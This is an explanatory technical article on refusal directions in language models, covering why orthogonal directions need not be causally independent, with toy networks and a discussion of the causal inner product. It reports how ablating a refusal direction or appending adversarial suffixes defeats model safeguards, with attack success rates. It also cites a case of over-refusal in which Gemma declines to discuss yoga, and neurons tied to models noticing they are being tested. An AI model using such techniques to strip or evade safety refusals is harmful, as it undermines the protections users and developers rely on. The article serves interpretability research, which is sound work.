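# Orthogonality and Causal Independence Among Refusal Directions in Language Models

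## Refusal directions and the interventions that test them

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for defamatory articles. A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that controls this behaviour. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Researchers first reported one such direction per model. Later work found several in the same model, some of them at right angles to each other, and it is unclear when two such directions are separate mechanisms.

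Research on refusal directions is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The number of mechanisms behind refusal matters in practice because a defence or measurement built around one mechanism misses any others. If there is only one, a single intervention can switch refusal off and a single monitor can track it.

### The residual stream

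A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

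The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. A vector added at one layer therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and until then it can affect what any later layer computes.

A normalisation step rescales the stream's vector before it enters each part of a layer. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe this step geometrically in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. One version, LayerNorm, removes the vector's component along the all-ones vector, then scales the remainder to a fixed length. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, does only the scaling. Both versions then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Under RMSNorm, a layer's input therefore depends on the stream's direction but not on its length, which tends to grow from layer to layer.

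### Inner product, projection and cosine similarity

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The length of x is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the length of r is 1, which makes r a unit vector. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths. For x and r it is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal, as r and v = (0, 1) are.

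The projection of x onto r is the part of x that lies along r. When r is a unit vector, the projection equals the inner product of x and r, multiplied by r, which here is (3, 0). The rest of x, (0, 4), is orthogonal to r. The same formulas hold when the vectors have thousands of entries.

Research on refusal uses cosine similarity to find the angle between two refusal directions. It also uses the cosine similarity between a direction and an activation to measure how strongly the model expresses that direction at a given token and layer.

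### Finding a direction

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on harmful and on harmless instructions, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied this subtraction to true and false statements. The resulting directions separated the two groups about as accurately as logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, and had more causal influence on the model's output.

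Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to refusal. They computed a difference at every layer and for each template token after the user's instruction, which gave them many candidate vectors per model. They then chose the one that did best on separate validation prompts, judged by whether it suppressed refusal when removed, produced refusal when added, and changed little else. Because this search is designed to select a single vector, it does not establish whether the other candidates were weaker copies of that vector or something else.

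### What ablation and addition test

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its projection on r:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

In the example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write the component back. Activation addition moves the activation along r by a chosen amount α:

x′ = x + α r

With α = 2, (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). The method goes back to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which built its vectors from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. In the refusal experiments, α was the length of d, so this shifted a harmless prompt's activation by the average gap between the two groups. The researchers made this change at only one layer and let the later layers process the changed activation.

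Adding r on harmless prompts tests whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, while ablating r on harmful prompts tests whether it is necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why neither result implies the other. They discuss a related technique, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, but the same logic applies here. Suppose components A and B both feed a component C, which produces the behaviour. If C needs both inputs, breaking either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either input is enough for C, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no visible effect.

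If either of two directions can produce refusal on its own, a researcher who ablates them one at a time would wrongly conclude that refusal depends on neither. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite attention components that stay inactive until another component fails, and in one measurement the replacement compensated for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

Ablation can also push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use, because it forces a component to zero, and zero has no special meaning for an activation. Some loss of refusal might then come from general disturbance rather than from removing the direction. Researchers commonly check for this by repeating the intervention with random directions. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compares both ablation and addition against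 random directions of matched length in two models.

Researchers also differ over what a positive result establishes. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the same two operations but claim only to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not to establish that it causally mediates refusal. The cautious reading seems better, because ablation removes everything in the model's activations along r. A fall in refusal shows that refusal depended on something there, but not what that was or whether the model has another way to produce refusals.

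### The single-direction result of 2024

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating one direction in each model lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

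Scores on standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic stayed close to their original values in most models, so general damage does not explain the loss of refusal. Accuracy did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

To compare ablation with other ways of defeating refusal, the same researchers used the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a classifier judges that the model has complied. They measured it after building the ablation into the model's weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating during the run. For Qwen 14B, the ASR rose from 9.5 percent to 84.3 percent. For Llama-2 70B, it rose from zero to only 4.4 percent with the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before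 a user's message), but it reached 62.9 percent without that prompt. An ASR therefore depends on the model, the prompt format and the judge as well as the direction, so two directions can be compared by their ASRs only if the other three stay fixed.

Ablation and addition show that a direction controls refusal. Changing the prompt alone can also affect how strongly the model expresses that direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions and appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make the model comply. The cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen for harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length left the similarity high. They tested this on one model with one adversarial suffix.

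They described their main result as "more of an existence proof" for such a direction, which does not rule out others. They did not settle whether the vector represents refusal, harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name.

### Several directions in one model

Researchers soon found other refusal directions. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) examined how safety training shifts a model's activations and found that several mutually orthogonal directions predict refusal, in addition to the dominant one. A direction can predict refusal without helping to produce it, so interventions give stronger evidence. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) provided this evidence by optimising directions that change refusal under intervention, including some orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Joad and colleagues extracted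 a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance.

Suppose two directions r and s are orthogonal and each passes both tests, so adding either one causes refusal and ablating either one prevents it. They might belong to two mechanisms, but they might also belong to the same one. For example, an early layer could write r when it detects a harmful request, a middle layer could read r and write s, and a late layer could read s and produce the refusal. Adding r would then trigger the whole chain, adding s would trigger only the last step, and ablating either would break the chain.

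Whether r and s are "independent" depends on which of three claims the word stands for.

The claim about angle is that r and s point in different directions. Anyone who has the two vectors can check this by computing their cosine similarity, without running the model again.

The claim about representation is that changing one direction does not affect the model's expression of the other. To check it, a researcher ablates r and measures how strongly the activations in later layers express s, then ablates s and measures r in the same way. The chain fails this check because the middle layer does not write s without r.

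The claim about behaviour is that r has the same effect on refusal whether or not someone has intervened on s. Testing this requires measuring refusal with neither direction ablated, with only r ablated, with only s ablated, and with both ablated. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests with neither ablated, 60 percent without r, 50 percent without s, and 20 percent without both. Ablating r lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points in either case, so the two effects do not interact on this scale. If the four rates were 90, 90, 90 and 10 percent, the effects would interact, because either direction alone would be enough to keep refusal at 90 percent.

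That second set of figures could come from two detectors that never influence each other's activity but can each trigger refusal. In that case, the claim about representation would be true and the claim about behaviour false. The reverse can also happen, because ablating r might change the strength of s only in layers too late to affect refusal.

Published work readily infers the other two from angles, partly because angles are easy to compute and partly because they are sometimes informative. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compared steering vectors built for various purposes in six models and found that the more closely a vector aligned with the refusal direction, the more it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal. But this result concerns overlap with one known direction and doesn't show that a vector orthogonal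 to it is harmless. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B varies with depth and is widest in the late layers. It argues from this that an input can activate one concept without the other where the two directions are nearly orthogonal. The geometry permits such an activation, but finding out whether any prompt produces it requires running the model.

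In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that are linked to remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Fixing these neurons at their average values suppressed the remarks and also lowered refusal. The researchers then repeated the intervention, but at each layer they kept only the part of the resulting change that was orthogonal to a difference-in-means refusal direction. This restored about half of the lost refusal. They attribute 4 to 10 percent of the loss to the missing remarks and the remaining 39 to 47 percent to unspoken awareness of being tested and other internal changes.

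That accounting relies heavily on orthogonality. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that difference-in-means does not capture every direction that mediates refusal. The projection would not affect a second refusal direction orthogonal to the preserved one, so any refusal lost along it would count towards the unexplained remainder. The remainder would also include any refusal lost indirectly, when the orthogonal part of the change alters what later layers write along the preserved direction.

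## What orthogonality guarantees inside one layer and across layers

Wollschläger and colleagues describe the intuition that orthogonal directions are independent because two orthogonal vectors can each act on a third without interfering with each other. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat orthogonality as one signal that two directions are causally unrelated, but concede that it is hard to define what it means for two directions in a network to "operate independently". One condition they consider sufficient is that moving along one direction does not shift the threshold at which the other changes the output. Measuring the angle between the directions does not test that condition.

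For two refusal directions r and v, both unit vectors, the argument from orthogonality to independence runs as follows:

1. r and v are orthogonal.
2. Ablating v therefore leaves the activation's component along r unchanged at that point in the network.
3. Later components detect r's signal by projecting the stream onto r itself.
4. Nothing that later layers write along r depends on how much of v the stream contains.
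5. No later component combines the two signals in a way that makes the effect of one depend on the other.
6. So r has the same effect on refusal whether or not someone has ablated v.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by algebra. Steps 3 to 5 are claims about the trained network, and knowing r and v is not enough to tell whether they are true.

### The one-layer identity

Ablating v replaces x with x′ = x − (v · x) v. The reading along r, meaning the inner product of r with the activation, is then

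r · x′ = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

because r · v = 0. Adding αv changes the reading by α(r · v), which is also zero. The result is exact and holds for every activation.

The guarantee fails if the angle between r and v is not exactly 90 degrees. If their cosine is c, ablating v lowers the reading r · x by c(v · x). Even a small cosine can therefore matter when the activation x has a large component along v. For example, if c = 0.1, v · x = 20 and r · x = 5, the reading falls from 5 to 3.

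Orthogonality also simplifies joint ablation. If r and v are orthogonal, ablating one and then the other removes both, in either order. Otherwise, ablating v after r generally puts some of r back, because v has a component along r.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, identifies a further benefit of orthogonality. Suppose a layer's output is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an amount that depends on the prompt. Deleting the term for one direction, v, leaves the other terms unchanged. Ablating v by projecting it out of the output deletes that term too, but also removes any component the other terms have along v. The two operations give the same result for all possible amounts if and only if the other directions are orthogonal to v.

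*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) models an activation as a linear sum of features, only a few of them active at once, and bounds the error in the model's output after someone changes one feature. The change adds little error even when the features' directions are only nearly orthogonal. But in place of step 4, the proof assumes that the features are set from outside, so changing one does not change the others.

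### A later layer can connect orthogonal directions

Toy network 1 satisfies steps 1 and 2 and violates step 4. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a finding about any real model. The stream has three dimensions, with r = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0). A single layer reads along v and writes along r:

x′ = x + r · ReLU(v · x)

ReLU is a nonlinear function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The stream starts at x = (1, 2, 0), and any ablation happens before the layer runs.

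| Intervention | Stream before the layer | Stream after the layer | Reading along r | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Ablate v | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate r | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Ablating v before the layer leaves the reading along r at 1, as the identity requires. After the layer, the reading along r is 1 instead of 3, because the layer had nothing along v to read and so wrote nothing along r. Ablating r before the layer leaves the reading along v at 2. Ablating r again after the layer, as directional ablation usually does, would remove the 2 that the layer wrote along r without changing the reading along v.

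The ReLU is not what connects the two directions. Without it, the layer would produce the same numbers on this input. For any linear layer x′ = x + Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, ablating an orthogonal v changes the later reading along r by

−(v · x)(r · Wv)

The factor r · Wv is the amount the layer writes along r for each unit of v in the stream. It depends on the layer's weights and can take any value even when r · v is zero. The same holds for layers that are far apart. Elhage and colleagues multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to get "virtual weights", which describe how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote.

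The ReLU makes the connection depend on the input. If the stream starts at (1, −2, 0), the layer writes nothing along r with or without v, so the reading along r is 1 either way. A researcher who tested only such inputs would find no influence of v on r.

Influence in this network runs one way, from v to r. In the linear version, r · Wv is 1 and v · Wr is 0. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference. Influence can run both ways if one layer reads v and writes r, and another reads r and writes v. Wollschläger and colleagues measured mutual influence between orthogonal refusal directions in real models.

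One-way influence also arises from the order in which a transformer computes. In the block that Khemais analyses, an attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer) writes to the stream, and the same layer's MLP then reads the normalised result. Ablating the head therefore changes the MLP's input and, in general, its output, but ablating the MLP cannot change what the head has already written. To a first approximation, ablating the head changes the MLP's output by the vector removed from the head's output, multiplied by the local slope of the normalisation and MLP together. The error in this approximation grows at most with the square of that vector's length, provided the slope does not change too quickly.

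Khemais tested how much this matters in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, a model that treated the components as independent predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately as the interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). The decline was gradual. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clean threshold between cases where the model worked and cases where it failed, but the threshold disappeared in the other 25.

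### Writing vectors and reading vectors

Step 3 assumes that the model writes and reads a feature along the same vector, but the two vectors can differ. A feature's writing vector is the direction along which the model adds it to the stream. Its reading vector is the direction onto which a later component projects the stream to detect it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set out the algebra. They use "representation vector" for the writing vector and "probe vector" for the reading vector. If the stream is a sum of features with amounts z₁, z₂ and so on, written along w₁, w₂ and so on, then the reading along u₁ is

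u₁ · x = z₁(u₁ · w₁) + z₂(u₁ · w₂) + …

Reading feature 1 accurately requires u₁ · w₁ to be close to 1 and u₁ to be nearly orthogonal to every other feature's writing vector. The writing vectors need not be orthogonal to each other, because w₁ · w₂ does not appear in the formula.

Toy network 2, also an illustration, shows two features that the model reads without interference although their writing vectors are only 45 degrees apart.

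| | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | w₁ = (1, 0) | u₁ = (1, −1) |
| Feature 2 | w₂ = (1, 1)/√2 | u₂ = (0, √2) |

The directions w₁ and w₂ are independent but not orthogonal, the reverse of toy network 1. Their cosine is 0.71, but u₁ · w₁ and u₂ · w₂ are both 1, and u₁ · w₂ and u₂ · w₁ are both 0. Adding any amount of w₁ to the stream therefore moves the reading of feature 1 by that amount and does not change the reading of feature 2. Likewise, adding w₂ moves only the reading of feature 2, by the amount added.

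Garg and colleagues construct sets of features whose writing vectors all point in nearly the same direction, whose reading vectors also all point in nearly the same direction, and in which each feature's writing vector is nearly orthogonal to its own reading vector. The readings still recover every feature to within a small error, as long as only a few features are active at once. The construction starts with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, one per feature, then adds a large multiple of one shared vector to every writing vector and a large multiple of another shared vector to every reading vector. The two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the original set, so they add almost nothing to the dot product of a reading vector and a writing vector, even though they largely determine the angles within each group.

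This freedom depends on the lengths of the vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all writing and reading vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each reading vector must nearly match its writing vector, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. The reading vectors in toy network 2 have length √2, so this result does not apply to them. Orthogonality is a better guide in a model where these vectors are short, but this has to be shown for each model.

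A difference-in-means refusal direction is closer to a writing vector than to a reading vector. If the residual stream is a sum of features, subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful prompts gives a sum of writing vectors, each weighted by how much that feature's average differs between the two groups. This sum reduces to a single feature's writing vector only if all other features have the same average in both groups. The cosine between two such directions compares two mixtures of writing vectors and gives no information about what later components read.

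Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a related split between detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They compared directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, ranging from the difference in means to a linear discriminant, which tilts away from directions along which activations vary widely within each class. For each direction, they measured how well it detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model when the change in the model's predictions on neutral text was held fixed. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in all three models and for both concepts. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

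In toy network 2, feature 2 adds variation along w₂ that is unrelated to feature 1. A good detector for feature 1 must therefore be orthogonal to w₂, which tilts it from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Researchers fitted the detector in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment to labelled data, but the model's own later layers might read a concept along yet other vectors.

### Why ordinary ablation fails in toy network 2

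Suppose the stream in toy network 2 contains 3 units of feature 1 and √2 units of feature 2. The stream is then (3, 0) + (1, 1) = (4, 1), and the two readings are 3 and 1.41. A researcher wants to set feature 1's reading to zero without changing feature 2.

| Intervention | Resulting stream | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Ablate the writing vector w₁ | (0, 1) | −1 | 1.41 |
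| Ablate the reading vector u₁, scaled to length 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 3.54 |
| Oblique projection | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |

Ablating w₁ leaves feature 2's reading unchanged but takes feature 1's reading past zero to −1, because it removes everything along w₁, including part of what feature 2 wrote. Feature 2 contributed (1, 1), of which (0, 1) remains, which gives −1 when read with u₁. Ablating u₁ sets feature 1's reading to zero but more than doubles feature 2's.

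Both ablations are orthogonal projections, which move the activation at right angles, in the Euclidean sense, onto the set of vectors that have no component along the ablated direction. The operation that works moves the activation along w₁ by exactly the amount that u₁ reads:

x′ = x − (u₁ · x) w₁ = (4, 1) − 3(1, 0) = (1, 1)

This is an oblique projection, because the movement is not at right angles to the set where it ends. If u₁ · w₁ were not 1, the formula would divide the subtracted term by u₁ · w₁. Ordinary directional ablation is the special case in which the reading and writing vectors are the same unit vector r, so it suits features for which the two vectors coincide.

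Research on removing concepts from activations gives more general versions. *LEACE* (2023) requires that no linear classifier can recover a concept after the projection. This determines which directions the projection must send to zero, but not where it must put the rest of the activation. Among the projections that meet this requirement, the orthogonal one is generally not the one that changes the activations least on average. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) also requires the projection to preserve exactly the covariance between the activations and another label that the researcher wants to keep. If the two features in toy network 2 vary independently across prompts, the two requirements together give the oblique projection above.

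Holstege and colleagues also show that the choice among these projections doesn't change the predictions of an unregularised linear classifier (one with no penalty on large weights) if it is retrained after the projection. The choice typically does change predictions when the later layers stay fixed, as they do in refusal experiments. An orthogonal ablation and an oblique one could therefore give different refusal rates for the same feature.

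Few refusal experiments can simply switch to the oblique version, because it requires the reading vector, which difference-in-means does not provide. A feature may also have several reading vectors, since different later components can read it along different vectors.

The same mismatch affects steering with a probe, a linear detector fitted to activations. Adding u₁ to (4, 1) gives (5, 0), which raises feature 1's reading from 3 to 5 but also lowers feature 2's from 1.41 to 0. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) warns about such side effects and says that adding a probe directly to an activation is valid only when the geometry is Euclidean.

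### Normalisation couples every direction

The step that rescales the stream before each part of a layer couples directions even when their reading and writing vectors match and no layer reads one and writes the other. Under RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned factors, a later component's reading along r is proportional to r · x divided by the length of x. Ablating an orthogonal v does not change r · x. It does shorten x:

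|x′|² = |x|² − (v · x)² = |x|²(1 − cos²(v, x))

The normalised reading along r therefore grows by the factor

1 / √(1 − cos²(v, x))

| Cosine between v and the activation | Increase in the normalised reading along r |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 67% |

The effect is small unless v makes up a substantial part of the activation. It applies to every direction orthogonal to v, including those unrelated to refusal. The cosine similarity between r and the activation rises by the same factor, since cosine also divides by the activation's length. Two researchers who ablate v and check r at the same point can therefore disagree if one measures the inner product, which stays the same, and the other measures the cosine, which rises.

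Activation addition usually has the opposite effect. If x has no component along v, adding αv lengthens x, so the normalised reading along r shrinks. When α is half the length of x, the reading falls by about 11 percent.

The learned factors multiply each entry of the normalised vector by a different number, so directions that are orthogonal in the stream may not be orthogonal in the input to a layer. For example, r = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, but learned factors of 2 and 1 change them to (2, 1)/√2 and (2, −1)/√2, whose cosine is 0.6.

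Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the rescaling effect in real models while studying self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates when researchers ablate an attention head. Ablation tends to shorten the stream, so normalisation amplifies what the other components have written. They estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 percent of the self-repair they observed. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the tokens where the head normally mattered most. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shortened the stream on about 91 percent of those tokens, and setting its output to zero shortened the stream on all of them.

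For refusal, this means that ablating v can strengthen r's signal, and the fall in refusal would then understate v's contribution.

### Routes by which orthogonal directions interact

- A layer can read one direction and write the other, as in toy network 1. In an MLP, whether a neuron is active depends on everything it reads, so two directions can be connected on harmful prompts and unconnected on harmless ones.

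- Attention can multiply the two signals. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that determines how much one token attends to another into products, each pairing a feature at the attending token with a feature at the other token. If r at one token pairs with v at another, ablating either removes the whole product. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they removed features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the token "Sally" in selected attention heads. The model then stopped completing a later "Aunt" with "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Attention can also conceal an effect, because the scores compete for a fixed total. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of two tokens that carry the same information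 and receive half the attention each. Suppressing the score of either one shifts its share to the other and leaves the output unchanged. Suppressing both changes it.

- Normalisation rescales every signal when any one of them changes. It does not explain all compensation between components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this in GPT-2 small, using a score that picks out backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the score became more accurate, rising from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the researchers held the normalisation scale at its original values during the ablation. The backups were therefore not a product of rescaling.

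- A later component can read both directions and trigger refusal when either signal is present. Ablating one direction then leaves the other's reading unchanged, so the interaction shows up only when a researcher ablates both and measures refusal.

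## The causal inner product and the choice of geometry

The angles discussed so far use the Euclidean inner product. Orthogonality under that product does not guarantee independence, but orthogonality under a different one might. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a causal inner product for the last step of a language model, where the model converts a vector into next-token probabilities. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal representations. Whether it is useful for studying refusal depends on how well the evidence supports it and on whether it carries over to the middle layers, where refusal directions lie.

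### Why output probabilities do not fix angles between token vectors

The theory uses two kinds of vector. The context vector λ(x) is the final vector the model computes at the last token of a text x. The token vector γ(y) is a learned vector for each token y in the vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

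where the sum runs over every token y′. Inner products between two token vectors do not appear in this formula. Anyone can therefore multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A without changing any logit:

(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ

For example, let A turn (a, b) into (a − 0.6b, b). Its inverse transpose turns (a, b) into (a, 0.6a + b).

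| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second token vector | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Context vector | (2, 1) | (2, 2.2) |
| Logits of the two tokens | 2 and 2.2 | 2 and 2.2 |
| Cosine between the token vectors | 0.51 | 0 |

The training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so it does not favour either version. Park and colleagues therefore see no obvious reason for Euclidean angles between token vectors to carry meaning.

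### Word pairs and causal separability

In this theory, a concept is any property of the next word, such as its language or whether it refers to a man or a woman, that can change while the word's other properties stay the same. Park and colleagues specify a concept by counterfactual word pairs that differ only in that property, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen) for male→female. A concept W has a linear representation among the token vectors if the differences within its pairs, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), all point in the same direction, written γ_W.

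Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male→female and English→French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to French and to Russian at once.

W also has a direction λ_W among the context vectors. Adding λ_W to a context vector makes W more likely and leaves every concept Z that is causally separable from W unchanged. The logit gap between "queen" and "king" is λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so these requirements amount to

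λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

In the terms used for features in the residual stream, λ_W is a writing vector and γ_W a reading vector.

### The definition and the estimate

A causal inner product is an inner product under which γ_W and γ_Z are orthogonal whenever the concepts W and Z are causally separable. Any inner product can be written as γᵀMγ′ for some symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying by M turns γ_W, the direction that measures W, into λ_W, the direction that changes it, up to length.

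The definition does not require inseparable concepts to be non-orthogonal. It also leaves the choice of M open, and for any set of linearly independent directions, meaningful or not, some M makes them all orthogonal. A researcher could therefore find an inner product that makes two refusal directions with a Euclidean cosine of 0.5 orthogonal. This would not be evidence that the directions are causally independent, because the researcher chose the inner product to fit them.

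Park and colleagues derive M from the vocabulary. They assume that, for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on any causally separable concept. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the list of tokens, not ordinary text, where French passages might mention men more often. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the two values are uncorrelated:

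λ_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ_Z = 0

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Substituting λ_W = Mγ_W gives γ_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ_Z = 0. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this becomes γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z = 0, which is the orthogonality that the definition demands. The estimate is therefore

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

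Other matrices meet the same conditions but give the separable concepts different relative lengths, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among these matrices. Separable concepts are at right angles under all of them, but the angles between directions that mix those concepts depend on the choice. For example, the cosine between the sum and the difference of two separable concepts is 0 if the concepts have equal length and 0.6 if one is twice as long as the other.

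Whitening the token vectors and then taking Euclidean inner products gives the same estimate. Whitening transforms the vectors so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The result doesn't depend on the starting coordinates, because multiplying every token vector by A also changes the covariance, and the two changes cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates and covariance [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]], so tokens with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. The inverse of this matrix is approximately [[1.56, −0.94], [−0.94, 1.56]].

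| Two directions among the token vectors | Euclidean cosine | Causal inner product | Causal cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 1) | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | −0.94 | −0.6 |

Let (1, 0) stand for concept 1 and (0.6, 1) for concept 2. Multiplying these vectors by the inverse covariance gives the matching directions among the context vectors, (1.56, −0.94) for concept 1 and (0, 1) for concept 2. Adding (1.56, −0.94) to a context vector raises the logit gap for concept 1 by 1.56 and leaves the gap for concept 2 unchanged. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the gap for concept 2 by 0.6.

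The Euclidean cosine between the two concepts' context directions is −0.51, while the cosine between their token directions is 0.51. For context vectors, the inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal uses Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. Researchers add refusal directions to activations, so these directions correspond to context directions, and the inverse covariance is the wrong matrix for them.

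### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested the theory in LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses 4,096-dimensional vectors. They collected 4 to 63 word pairs for each of 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities, capitalisation and translation between languages.

To check whether the pairs for a concept share a direction, they held out one pair at a time and projected its difference onto the average difference of the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out differences aligned with the average much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as (bus, seats).

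Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product. Directions for related concepts overlapped more, with verb forms in one cluster and language pairs in another. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have different ones.

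The directions also worked for detection and steering. The French→Spanish token direction separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male→female direction did not. For steering, the researchers used 15 prompts whose most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male→female context direction raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to "king".

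The steering result is not separate evidence for the inner product. Adding αλ_W at the last layer changes the logit gap between "King" and "king" by exactly α λ_W · (γ(King) − γ(king)). Since λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, this change is α times the causal inner product of γ_W with the capitalisation difference. Measuring the side effect is therefore the same as measuring the inner product, and there are no later layers that could respond to the change.

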